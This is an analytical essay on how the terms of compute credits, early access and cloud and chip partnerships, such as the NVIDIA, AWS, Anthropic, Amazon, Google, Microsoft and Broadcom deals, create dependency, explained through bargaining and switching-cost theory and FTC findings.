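# How the terms of compute credits, early access and AI partnerships create dependency

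## What do compute credits, early access and partnerships commit an organisation to?

Training and running AI models takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and time on them. Compute is expensive, often scarce, and mostly controlled by a few large companies. Those companies, and the developers who build models on their machines, regularly offer others access on special terms. A university laboratory might get a year's free use of a cloud service, or a bank might try a new model some weeks before its competitors. In the largest deals, an AI developer may take billions of dollars from a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft) and promise to buy that provider's services in return. The offers nearly always come with conditions. An organisation becomes dependent when those conditions, or the software and habits that develop around the offer,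 make it too hard to leave or to refuse worse terms later.

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, also runs cloud services. Its Cloud Agreement of September 2025 has a separate section on free and "pre-release" products (betas, developer previews and early access). NVIDIA sets limits on how much and how long customers may use these products, and standard charges may apply once a customer exceeds those limits or the early-access programme ends. Access stops automatically, without notice, when the trial period runs out, and NVIDIA may end it sooner "at any time for any reason". To end a paying subscriber's access, NVIDIA needs a listed reason, such as a breach of the agreement, and must give written notice. Users of a free product get no service guarantee, and NVIDIA has no duty to defend them if a third party sues over intellectual property.

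Further conditions apply to every customer, paying or not. Customers may not disclose benchmark results for the service, or for NVIDIA's chips, to outsiders without written permission. A start-up that finds an early-access service slower than a rival's therefore has to ask NVIDIA before sharing those results outside the company. Customers also may not use the service to develop competing products. If they choose to send in suggestions or bug reports, NVIDIA receives a perpetual and irrevocable licence to exploit them.

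Much of this is ordinary for unfinished software. NVIDIA warns customers that pre-release versions are not meant for business-critical systems, and customers can leave the arrangement at any time. Core42, an Abu Dhabi provider that rents out AI chips, has harsher trial terms. Its *GPUaaS Services Policy* allows it to suspend or end a trial without notice or liability, including a trial that runs on promotional credits. The trial comes with no service levels, and the main agreement's security clause does not apply to it. Core42 may also delete the customer's data when the trial ends, so the customer has to export it beforehand.

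Many organisations accept such terms because they could not otherwise do the work. Reflection, a start-up developing models that anyone can download, rents high-end NVIDIA chips from SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, for $150 million a month, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*. The deal gave Reflection chips at once and spared it the cost of building a data centre. Some kinds of access cannot be bought. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives outside researchers free credits for its public models but offers unreleased ones only to a very limited number of testing partners, so a safety researcher who wants to examine a model before its release needs an invitation.

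### The chain from chip maker to user

Broadly, chip makers sell to cloud providers, who rent machines to frontier labs (companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that develop the most capable models). The labs sell access to their models to businesses and governments, and give some access to researchers and to the evaluators who test models for safety.

An AI company that has made long commitments to its suppliers may seek similar commitments from its customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported from the company's IPO prospectus that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases. It must pay much of that sum however little customers use its models, while many of those customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has responded by steering business customers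 towards multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, which offer lower prices in exchange for minimum spending.

The companies in the chain also have several roles at once. Amazon and Google both design AI chips and rent them out. Along with Microsoft, they sell compute to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and build competing ones. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn things from its orders that would help them compete, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* reports that NVIDIA has become one of the most active backers of AI start-ups, small cloud providers and frontier labs, largely to keep demand for its chips strong. For example, NVIDIA invested $800 million in Reflection,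 which now pays SpaceXAI, itself a model developer, to use chips that SpaceX bought from NVIDIA.

Owning a stake does not always bring a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", and *Adding it Up*, a newsletter analysis of the amended prospectus (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), gives ownership caps of 12 percent for Amazon and 14.99 percent for Google. Any leverage those two have over Anthropic must therefore come mostly from something other than shareholder votes, probably compute. Outsiders will struggle to trace that leverage, especially a hospital or ministry that buys Claude through a reseller. Cape Fear Advisors compared the prospectus with the partners' own 2026 filings and counted eighteen supply, investment and hosting ties, only four of which were named on both sides.

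### Credits, preferential access and partnerships

Compute credits are prepaid or donated usage, normally valid only with the provider that issued them and only for a limited time. The first commitment they bring is spending. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes its promotional credit as "a means to provide an incentive to use our Services". The credit covers only services that AWS designates, and AWS bills the recipient for everything else and for any use beyond the balance. Credits for research and for non-profit organisations lapse after a year, and AWS may cancel any credit at any time. Under another programme, AWS gives recipients $250 when they join and more only after they have run up charges that they must pay. Under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), even credits bought with cash expire after a year, or immediately if the customer closes its account.

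Credits also come with conditions on publicity and information. Recipients of AWS credit may not announce it without AWS's consent, but AWS may use the names of research and non-profit recipients to promote its programmes. Recipients must also keep strictly confidential what they learn about AWS's services by using them, including their security, which is a serious restriction for a laboratory that studies the security of cloud systems. Under rules dated August 2026, researchers who receive Anthropic's AI for Science credits must take part in surveys and interviews, whose transcripts Anthropic may keep and study. They must also let Anthropic use their names, photographs and voices in advertising in perpetuity. Anthropic decides how much credit each researcher gets and may cancel the programme at will.

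Preferential access means that selected parties can use a model or scarce computing power earlier or on better terms than others. The provider often wants something besides money in return. Under NVIDIA's early-access agreement, users must report bugs, refrain from developing competing products, and not disclose their measurements without NVIDIA's consent. The last condition amounts to review before publication, though the agreement does not use that phrase.

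Partnerships are larger and last longer than credits or early access, and usually combine money, compute and a sales channel. The provider may ask for a share of revenue, rights to the technology, or a promise to favour its cloud. BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), a law firm's comparison of two such deals, reports that Microsoft obtained access to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, a large equity stake and a share of revenue. Amazon obtained much less by contract from Anthropic. It became the lab's primary cloud provider and training partner, and it sells Claude to its own cloud customers, but it has no comparable rights to the technology.

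These kinds of offer overlap. For example, an AWS credit for an agreed project, with a defined scope and progress reports, is already a small partnership.

### The vocabulary of the contracts

A few terms recur in deals of all sizes. One is the minimum commitment, also called take-or-pay, in which the buyer promises to pay a set sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Core42's terms for reserved servers, for example, require the customer to pay the fees in full "regardless of the actual use".

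Exclusivity is a promise to buy from, sell through or work with only one partner. A right of first refusal is less restrictive because the organisation can still seek other offers, but it must give the partner a chance to match an offer before accepting it. Rivals may not bother to bid if they expect the partner to match them.

With milestone-tied financing, the funder releases money only when the recipient meets agreed targets, such as revenue or delivered capacity. AWS does the same with credits on a small scale. If a project has milestones, AWS issues the credit only after confirming that the recipient has reached them.

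A no-fault exit is a right to end a contract on notice without showing that the other side broke it. Reflection and SpaceXAI each have one, at 90 days' notice, after the first three months. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX contain a similar right. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that either side can give notice from January 2027, before the long-term capacity meant to replace SpaceX's has arrived. Both parties have the same right, but a customer that loses its only machines is likely to be in more trouble than a provider that loses a customer. How much trouble each is in depends on what alternatives it could find during the notice period, which is why bargaining theory is relevant here.

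### Written terms, technical ties and unwritten expectations

An organisation can become dependent through the terms it signs, the systems it builds or the benefits it hopes to receive. Written terms are the most visible of these and perhaps the easiest to change. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft have revised theirs several times, and OpenAI is now freer to use other clouds.

Technical ties are code written for one provider's system, models tuned to one type of chip, and staff who know only one set of tools. According to BCLP, such ties "cannot be unwound merely by negotiation". Moving a family of models from one chip design to another takes a lot of engineering, and the models may run worse afterwards. The money, time and lost work involved are the switching cost. Anthropic, for example, built its own software for assigning jobs to machines so that it could spread its work across chips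 from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. By its own account, this took years of significant investment. A start-up or a university department could hardly do the same, so it may be unable to leave a provider in practice even when its contract allows it to.

Unwritten expectations are harder to document. The most common is probably the hope of renewal. AWS asks researchers who apply for further credit to share the outcomes and milestones they have reached. No clause requires those outcomes to be flattering, and AWS may well renew credits for people who criticise it. But a researcher whose next year of work depends on renewal has a reason to be careful, even if nobody tells them to be. AWS addresses a similar risk in its terms for contractors who use credits on government projects. They must tell the government about the credits and make sure that the credits do not "improperly influence your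 objectivity", particularly where the government expects neutral advice on cloud services. This doesn't prove that credits sway people, but it does show that AWS thought the risk real enough to write a clause about. The clause protects government bodies, and there is no equivalent for readers of scientific papers.

Most large organisations already have procedures for assessing and monitoring outside suppliers, known as third-party risk management. Reviewers usually ask about security and outages, such as whether the supplier encrypts data, which certificates it holds and how quickly it can restore a failed service. These questions work reasonably well for written terms, provided that reviewers ask them about the right document. For example, a team that had vetted Core42's paid service would have checked promises that do not cover the trial. A free offer may also never reach the reviewers,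 because there is no purchase to approve.

This kind of check misses technical ties because the supplier answers the questionnaire, but the ties are in the customer's own code and in what its staff know how to do. The hope of renewal is not recorded anywhere, and the employee who feels it is often the one who fills in the form. A supplier can therefore have excellent security and almost no outages and still be very hard to leave. Good service may even make leaving harder, because after a year without a failure the customer has little reason to keep a second supplier's system working.

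## Why can a generous offer weaken an organisation's later bargaining position?

A supplier can raise its price or tighten its terms until the customer would do better elsewhere. That limit depends on the customer's outside option, which is the best result it could get if talks broke down. A year of free compute can weaken this option by making the supplier's rivals much less useful to the customer, even though the same rivals are still there at the same prices. The supplier can then ask for more.

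The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that power belongs to a relation between two parties, so it makes little sense to call anyone powerful without saying over whom. One side's power equals the other side's dependence, or P(x over y) = D(y on x). Dependence rises with how much y wants what x can provide, and falls with how easily y can get the same thing elsewhere. Emerson also considered what it would take to use the alternatives. A second cloud provider may want a laboratory's business, but it is a poor alternative if the laboratory would first have to spend six months rewriting its code.

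Compute credits can increase a laboratory's dependence on the provider in two ways. A laboratory with free compute takes on projects it could not otherwise afford and promises results to its funders, so it needs more compute. Its technical ties to the provider also grow, which makes the alternatives more expensive. This can happen even if the provider did not plan it. Emerson defined power as the resistance that one party could overcome in another, whether or not it ever tries.

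In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) developed resource dependence theory, which examines how outsiders control an organisation through the resources it needs, and how concentrated and available those resources are. One of their case studies covered American defence contractors, which are subject to government control. In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry (2013) considers the theory arguably the most comprehensive of the competing theories of its time about organisations and their environments. The theory implies that spending is a bad measure of dependence on compute credits, because a free service ranks last among suppliers by cost even if the organisation could not work for a week without it.

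### A worked example

Suppose provider A's service is worth 100 a year to a buyer. Rival B's service is worth 95 and costs 60, so the buyer would gain 35 a year by using B. A must offer the buyer at least the same gain, so it can charge at most 65.

A now offers a credit worth 30. The buyer accepts and builds its systems on A. Switching away from A would then cost the buyer 40, or 20 a year if spread over the next two years.

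| Per year | Before building on A | After building on A |
|---|---|---|
| Value of B's service | 95 | 95 |
| B's price | 60 | 60 |
| Cost of moving to B | 0 | 20 |
| Buyer's outside option | 35 | 15 |
| Most that A can charge | 65 | 85 |

Over the two years, A can charge the buyer 40 more than it could have charged a customer who was free to switch. The buyer received 30 at the start, so it ends up 10 worse off. A's service has not improved, and B's has not become worse or more expensive.

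A can charge at most 85, and may well charge less. If A adds less than 15 a year, the buyer still gains overall. If the extra charges fall due one and two years after the credit, A has in effect lent the buyer 30 at an interest rate of about 22 percent. A start-up that cannot borrow at a lower rate might be right to accept, although it will only learn A's rate afterwards.

A can also take its extra 20 a year in a form other than money. It could leave the price at 65 and ask for a say over what the buyer publishes, or forbid some uses of the service, so long as the concession costs the buyer no more than 20. In Emerson's account, which deliberately does not confine power to one domain, a party that depends on another for one thing may give way on something quite different. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics of switching costs, make the related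 point that a seller can lower quality for captive customers instead of raising the price. A finance department that would notice a bill rising from 65 to 85 would probably not notice a new clause about publication.

That 20 covers only the buyer's own losses. Suppose that publishing an unwelcome finding about A's product is worth 5 a year to a laboratory but far more to the people who use the product. A can get the laboratory to keep quiet because the laboratory loses only 5 by doing so, and the users' loss does not enter the bargain. A dependent organisation therefore loses least by making concessions at the expense of outsiders. This seems to me the most worrying feature of the example, because much of the value of safety research goes to people outside the organisation that does it.

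Emerson also described how the weaker side may come to accept such demands by changing its own values until meeting them no longer hurts, which he called cost reduction. The weaker side remains just as dependent, and further demands can follow. For example, a research group that has come to see a provider's review of its papers as ordinary courtesy would truthfully report that nobody had pressured it.

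### Hold-up and the gaps in contracts

Hold-up means using a partner's past investment in a relationship to extract better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the daily costs of $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 to run it. The next-best customer at that site would pay only $3,500, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in even less. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment to just above $3,500, and the owner will still do better by continuing to print for it than by switching. The publisher then gains nearly $2,000 a day at the owner's expense.

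The owner can do the same to the publisher. If a newspaper has no other press available at short notice, the owner can invent a breakdown or high maintenance costs and demand more than $5,500. An enforceable contract gives only partial protection, because a newspaper cannot stop printing while it waits for a judgment. An AI company whose product runs on one provider's machines would be in a similar position.

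In both examples, there was much less competition after the investment than before it. The economist Oliver Williamson, whom Farrell and Klemperer quote, called this change the "fundamental transformation". An organisation that chose its provider from five bidders may therefore have only one serious offer at renewal.

The buyer could ask A to put the price of 65 in a two-year contract. That would help, but no contract covers everything, and Grossman and Hart (1986) argue in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that the owner of the asset decides whatever the contract leaves out. Suppose a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract does not mention a second run, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. In their model, the two sides renegotiate and the run goes ahead, but a printer that owns the press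 gets a larger share of the gain because it could have refused. The share each side expects to get later also affects how it invests beforehand.

Cloud providers own their machines, and AI developers control their unreleased models. If a contract fixes the price but does not mention newer models or who goes first when chips run short, the provider or developer decides, and can charge the buyer for a favourable decision. The terms of free offers often go further and explicitly give the provider discretion. AWS, for example, can cancel any credit at any time. Some of this control is reasonable. Hart, in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, compares the right to decide what a contract leaves open to any other good, which is sometimes best given to one owner and sometimes best divided. A provider could hardly run a data centre if every holder of free credits had a say in how it used the machines.

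### Would competition repay the buyer in advance?

The worked example assumed a credit of 30. But if A expects to collect an extra 40 from a captive customer, it should be willing to pay up to 40 to win that customer, and so should any rival with the same prospects.

Farrell and Klemperer model this with two identical firms and two periods. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and the customer's switching cost is s. In the second period the rival would charge c₂, but the customer would also have to pay s to move, so the firm that already has the customer can charge up to c₂ + s. Both firms expect this, so in the first period they compete for the later profit until the price falls to c₁ − s. Over both periods the customer pays (c₁ − s) + (c₂ + s) = c₁ + c₂, the same as if there were no switching cost.

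In the worked example s is 40, so the opening credit should rise to 40. The buyer then receives in advance everything that A will later take, and nobody is exploited, though someone who looked only at the later bills would think otherwise. In this simple model, the credit rises to 40 even if the buyer does not foresee the later price, because far-sighted firms compete for the buyer.

Farrell and Klemperer do not think that real markets usually work so well. One reason is that future terms may be unclear. When providers differ in what they will later charge, the result depends on whether customers can tell which will be cheaper. Terms other than price are even harder to foresee. For example, a provider that has not yet thought of asking for a say over publication will not pay for one in advance.

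The supplier may also have few rivals. Companies with many locked-in customers tend to concentrate on them and compete less for other companies' customers. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices and profits overall. For profits, however, they knew of no convincing evidence from real markets, only a laboratory experiment that supported the conclusion. A researcher who wants to study one particular unreleased model has no other supplier, so the developer doesn't need to improve its offer.

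The person who accepts the offer may not bear the later cost. A research group might use the credit while the university pays the bills two years later, when the head of the group may have left. A credit of 40 does not compensate the people who pay if somebody else has spent it. Providers may also spend their expected profits on marketing, as Farrell and Klemperer point out, which does not help the customer's budget.

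Low opening prices also tend to make customers buy too much while the service is cheap and too little once it is expensive. With cloud computing, heavy use in the free period probably means customers build more software for that provider, so moving may cost well over the 40 expected at the start.

Some evidence comes from a 1993 study by Shane Greenstein, cited by Farrell and Klemperer, of mainframe computers that US federal agencies bought in the 1970s. Agencies tended to buy again from the vendor they already had, even after Greenstein controlled for other influences on the match between agency and vendor. That fits the theory of switching costs, but it does not show whether the agencies' initial terms were good enough to make up for any lock-in.

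### When the provider depends on the buyer too

The main objection to this argument is that dependence can be mutual. If A can rent the same machines to someone else the next day, it loses very little when the buyer leaves. But if A has built a data centre for this buyer and nobody else would pay more than 55 a year for it, A is in the same position as the press owner. Any price between 55 and 85 then leaves both sides better off than parting, and the buyer has a real chance of bargaining the price down. A developer as large as OpenAI may matter a great deal to a supplier such as Microsoft, but a university department rarely matters that much to any cloud provider.

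Emerson observed that when two parties depend heavily and equally on each other, each can still exert "profound control" over the other. This mutual control may protect both from high prices, but it is less reassuring to outsiders, because each party has a strong reason not to publish anything that would damage its partner.

Emerson listed four ways in which an unequal relation can become more equal. The weaker party can want less of what the stronger one provides, find other sources of it, make the stronger party value the relationship more, or join with others so that the stronger party has fewer alternatives. Finding other sources has the most obvious effect in the worked example. If the buyer keeps its software portable enough that moving costs 10 instead of 40, A's ceiling falls from 85 to 70.

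Long contracts can also protect the weaker side, though people who worry about dependence often have them in mind. If A must charge 65 for the full two years and cannot worsen its other terms, the credit of 30 is a clear gain. But the protection ends with the contract, and a no-fault exit clause like the one between Anthropic and SpaceX shortens it to the notice period.

Reputation may protect a customer where the contract does not. Klein and colleagues argue that a company will treat its partner fairly as long as the future business it would lose is worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. This protection is weak near the end of a relationship, and probably also when customers have agreed to keep their dealings with a provider confidential, because other customers will not hear how the provider behaved.

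A contract that protects one side can expose the other. Klein and colleagues describe a ten-year contract from 1919 in which General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body. This made it safe for Fisher to invest in specialised stamping machines, but left General Motors open to a monopoly price. The contract therefore set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent, with further limits based on what other buyers paid, and sent disputes to arbitration.

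Demand for closed cars then grew far more than the parties had expected. General Motors came to think the price was much too high, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' own. By 1924 General Motors found the arrangement intolerable, and in 1926 it completed a merger with Fisher. The case has become a standard example of hold-up, but Ronald Coase and others criticised the account and Klein defended it in 2000, according to Wikisum's *Fisher-General Motors and the nature of the firm*, a set of graduate students' notes.

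### Favouring a giver without any threat

Hold-up works because the provider could make the customer worse off. A gift can influence people even when the giver has no such power, because people feel a pull to return favours, known as reciprocity. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) designed an experiment to separate this pull from any hope of future reward.

The experiment involved 356 students in Munich. In the main version, a decision maker received a fixed wage to choose between two producers' products on behalf of a client. The products were simple lotteries with different payoffs. Before the choice, one of the producers could give the decision maker two tokens, a tenth of the wage for the round. The producer had to decide on the gift before seeing the products, so the decision maker could not infer anything about quality from it. Everyone was anonymous and changed partners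 after each round, and the producers never learned which product the decision maker had picked, so nobody could reward or punish the choice later.

Decision makers chose the giver's product 68 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent in a version without gifts. In some rounds that product was so much worse that no sensible client would have wanted it, whatever their attitude to risk. Almost half of the decision makers who had received a gift chose it anyway, compared with fewer than one in ten in the version without gifts. When a producer could have given a gift but didn't, decision makers chose its product only 21 percent of the time. If people react to cloud providers in the same way, a provider that offers no credits may lose customers who have come to expect them, even when its service is better.

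The gift had less effect when the decision makers were buying for themselves than when somebody else was paying, and none when the giver's product was much worse. Telling the clients about the gift and the choice made little difference. Giving the decision makers a share in the client's profits weakened the effect, but clients offered one in only 30 percent of cases. The published version of *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017) reports that the decision makers responded strongly to the gift even though they understood what the giver wanted.

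The experiment shows convincingly that a gift alone can sway a choice, but it is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a real organisation. The participants were students who decided alone and for small sums, whereas a cloud contract may pass through several departments. One also cannot simply scale the result up to a large credit. When Malmendier and Schmidt tripled the gift, the share choosing the giver's product fell to 50 percent, perhaps because people expect a gift that costs the giver little and helps them a lot.

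The comparison between choosing for oneself and choosing for others probably applies best to these offers. A start-up founder who favours a generous provider bears the consequences of any mistake, but an official who buys for a ministry does not, and neither does a researcher whose gratitude adds to sponsorship bias in published work. Keeping a second supplier ready would reduce the risk of hold-up, but it would do little to limit the influence of gratitude, because the person who received the credits would still make the choice.

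## What do cloud companies and chip suppliers ask of the AI developers they fund?

A frontier lab places very large orders for compute, builds models that a cloud provider can resell, and knows how to train them. A provider that funds one can therefore ask for far more than it could from a university department. Most of these contracts are secret. The fullest account of them comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer regulator, which can compel companies to hand over documents for research. It sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2024, and its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (FTC, 2025) a year later.

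The staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using documents from before October 2024. To protect trade secrets, they blacked out or combined many of the details, so they often report that "at least one" partnership had a certain term without saying which. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

### Terms in the first three partnerships

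According to press reports that the staff collected, Microsoft had by then put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic. In return, the providers received shares or a claim on profits, as well as a share of revenue, which reportedly included a developer's direct sales to its own customers. A provider with that right earns money even from customers who avoid its cloud. Some of the companies had discussed whether the provider might one day buy the developer outright, though others were less receptive.

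At least one provider could advise its partner's leadership, and at least one was entitled to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The staff noted that providers used such rights to very different degrees. All three providers also build their own models, so advance notice can let them learn a competitor's plans while there is still time to object.

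OpenAI publicly called Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. Other agreements had parity clauses, which oblige the developer to treat the provider's platform at least as well as its other sales channels. One provider said it had sought parity in release dates, features, prices, marketing and the pay of the developer's salespeople. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a model through its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud, and could not keep a substantially better model for its own customers. Such clauses make it harder for a developer to win customers from the cloud provider that resells its models.

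The developers also promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the FTC staff called "circular spending". For example, Amazon first invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which reportedly agreed in 2023 to spend the same amount with AWS over five years. Amazon would thus get its $4 billion back as cloud revenue. If supplying the service cost Amazon, say, $2.5 billion, the shares would really have cost it that much. The saving disappears, however, if Amazon could have rented the same machines to somebody else at full price, which is quite likely when chips are scarce.

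One company had said publicly that separate teams decided on investments and cloud contracts. Internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked, and one provider listed the prospect of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another provider expected to lose little if its partner ran out of money, because it could resell the machines or use them itself. It was in the same position as the supplier in the earlier worked example that can easily find another tenant.

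Several partnerships gave the provider access to the developer's models, training methods or source code, and some included a right to commercialise them. One provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive, and another planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. In at least one partnership, the companies placed engineers in each other's teams. At least one provider could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue. Another provider likened its partner to a crystal ball that would show it which data centres to build. The provider keeps what it has learned even after the developer leaves and its payments end.

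The companies also designed chips together. Anthropic has worked with Amazon's chip designers on Trainium, an AI chip that Amazon rents out only through its own cloud. Anthropic gets hardware suited to its models, and Amazon gets advice from a very demanding customer. At least one provider also wanted to ensure that a major developer did not train solely on a competitor's chips. Software for Trainium does not run on other chips, so each improvement gives the developer more reason to stay and makes leaving more expensive. Moving to another cloud may also take a long time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and the staff found changes in its public code suggesting that it was still moving 17 months later.

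The developers got a lot in return. Some of their discounts were much larger than those the providers advertised, although the staff could not compare them with the private discounts given to other big customers. Microsoft built one of the world's largest supercomputers for OpenAI's exclusive use. The developers also got help from the providers' engineers and a way to reach the providers' business customers. In 2023, by contrast, one developer told reporters that renting AI servers was "literally not possible" without an existing contract or payment in advance. One provider admitted internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods.

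In the last part of their study, the staff warned that such terms could harm competition by raising switching costs, leaving less compute for other developers and giving the providers an information advantage. They also suggested that developers might accept longer spending commitments when these are bundled with investment. The staff said that a proper analysis of these possible effects would need evidence from companies outside the study. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, joined by Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, dissented from this part of the study. Holyoak valued the more detailed picture of the partnerships and disputed no particular term in it. The findings about the contracts' terms are therefore better supported than the warnings about their effects.

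### What Anthropic must pay

The FTC staff could cite public reports that Anthropic had committed at least $7 billion in total to Amazon and Google. By November 2026, Anthropic's minimum commitment to the two companies was $231.3 billion. Anthropic disclosed that figure because it sold shares to the public in 2026 and had to describe its obligations to investors. In the version of its prospectus filed on 2 November, its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

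In *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, the newsletter writer Sean (2026) set out the terms for the three largest cloud providers.

| Provider | Minimum | Period | If Anthropic uses less or wants to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the shortfall, and can cancel only for a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
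| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only for Microsoft's breach, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

The payment for a shortfall is called a true-up. Beyond its minimum commitment to Google, Anthropic expects to take more Google chips between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion.

Anthropic can leave its contracts with Amazon and Microsoft only because of a failure by the provider. It can't leave because demand for Claude has fallen or another company has built a cheaper chip. Its contracts with SpaceX are much looser, since either side can end them on notice.

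A minimum commitment makes it harder for a buyer to leave when the service gets worse. In the earlier example, the buyer could pay A 65 for a service worth 100, or pay B 60 for one worth 95. Suppose it has promised A the 65 regardless of use. Staying with A gives it a net gain of 35. If it moves to B, it receives 95 but pays the two providers a total of 125, a net loss of 30. The contract protects the buyer from a higher price, but A could reduce the service's annual value by almost 65 before switching became worthwhile. The buyer therefore depends heavily on what the contract promises about quality, delivery dates and access to new chips.

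Anthropic has one remedy that the buyer in the example lacks. Because it keeps needing more compute, it can give its next order to whichever supplier has treated it best. Sean calculates that the three minimums, spread evenly over the contracts, come to about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of more than $39 billion, and was rising fast. The remedy would become much weaker if that growth stopped.

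About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion belongs to arrangements that a party can still terminate or that depend on conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investment firm's note. Payments of about $69.8 billion fall due within twelve months of 30 September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover those payments. It expects nearly half of the $895.4 billion to fall due before the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year. To pay that, Anthropic will need either much higher revenue or much more outside money.

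### The money that comes back

AI developers get some of their outside funding from the companies that supply their computing. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS. The later money depends on commercial milestones, according to the investor newsletter Augment Pulse, which cites CNBC. The contracts Anthropic published with its prospectus measure these milestones in units of computing capacity, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

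The arrangement works roughly in this order: Amazon brings new computing capacity online for Anthropic, Anthropic pays for it under the ten-year commitment, and Amazon releases more of its investment as the capacity reaches the agreed levels. If Amazon builds late, Anthropic might have to wait for both the capacity and the investment.

Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic reaching agreed revenue targets, so the money is most likely to arrive when Anthropic needs it least. If revenue stalled, Google could withhold the money while Anthropic still owed Google the minimum on its cloud contract. The published contracts omit the revenue targets, Amazon's capacity levels and several of the prices at which financing converts into shares. Outside investors can see that the conditions exist but can't tell how close Anthropic is to meeting them.

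Even the value of past financing is uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon's and Anthropic's filings give values $15.7 billion apart for the same notes, a form of debt. Different dates or accounting methods may explain some of the gap.

In November 2025, Microsoft committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic and NVIDIA committed up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

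"Circular", meaning that companies pass the same money back and forth, describes these deals less accurately than it did in 2023. Amazon's first investment was as large as Anthropic's first commitment, so in principle Anthropic could have paid the whole bill with Amazon's money. The investment that Amazon offered in April 2026 would cover less than a quarter of the $110 billion minimum, even if Anthropic reached every milestone. Microsoft's $5 billion would cover about a ninth of what Anthropic now owes Microsoft. Anthropic must raise the rest from customers, shareholders or lenders, so it carries much more of the risk if customers stop buying.

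### Broadcom's chip notes

Broadcom is a chip company that helps others turn their designs into working hardware. Google owns the design of its AI chips, called TPUs, and Broadcom converts it into a form that a factory can produce. Broadcom also leases chips to Anthropic and lends it the money to pay for the lease.

Under an agreement that took effect in March 2026, a subsidiary of Anthropic owes Broadcom a quarterly fee for leased equipment. Anthropic can cover the fee by issuing notes to Broadcom, up to a total of $42 billion, but it receives no cash from them. Each note normally carries interest at 9 percent a year, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it, so the interest earns interest too, as Rijo explains.

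If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and left the note outstanding for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion, or $1.90 billion at the higher rate. In the meantime, it would have used the chips and kept its cash for other things. The loan is expensive but sensible if the chips bring in enough revenue. Otherwise, Anthropic is left with a growing debt for chips that may already be outdated.

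Anthropic's Broadcom leases come to $161.2 billion, according to Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026), so $42 billion in notes could pay for about a quarter of them at most. Anthropic warned investors that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, as Dina noted in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (2026). A lender normally wants its borrower to be careful with new commitments, but Broadcom also supplies the chips, so it has a reason to want larger orders.

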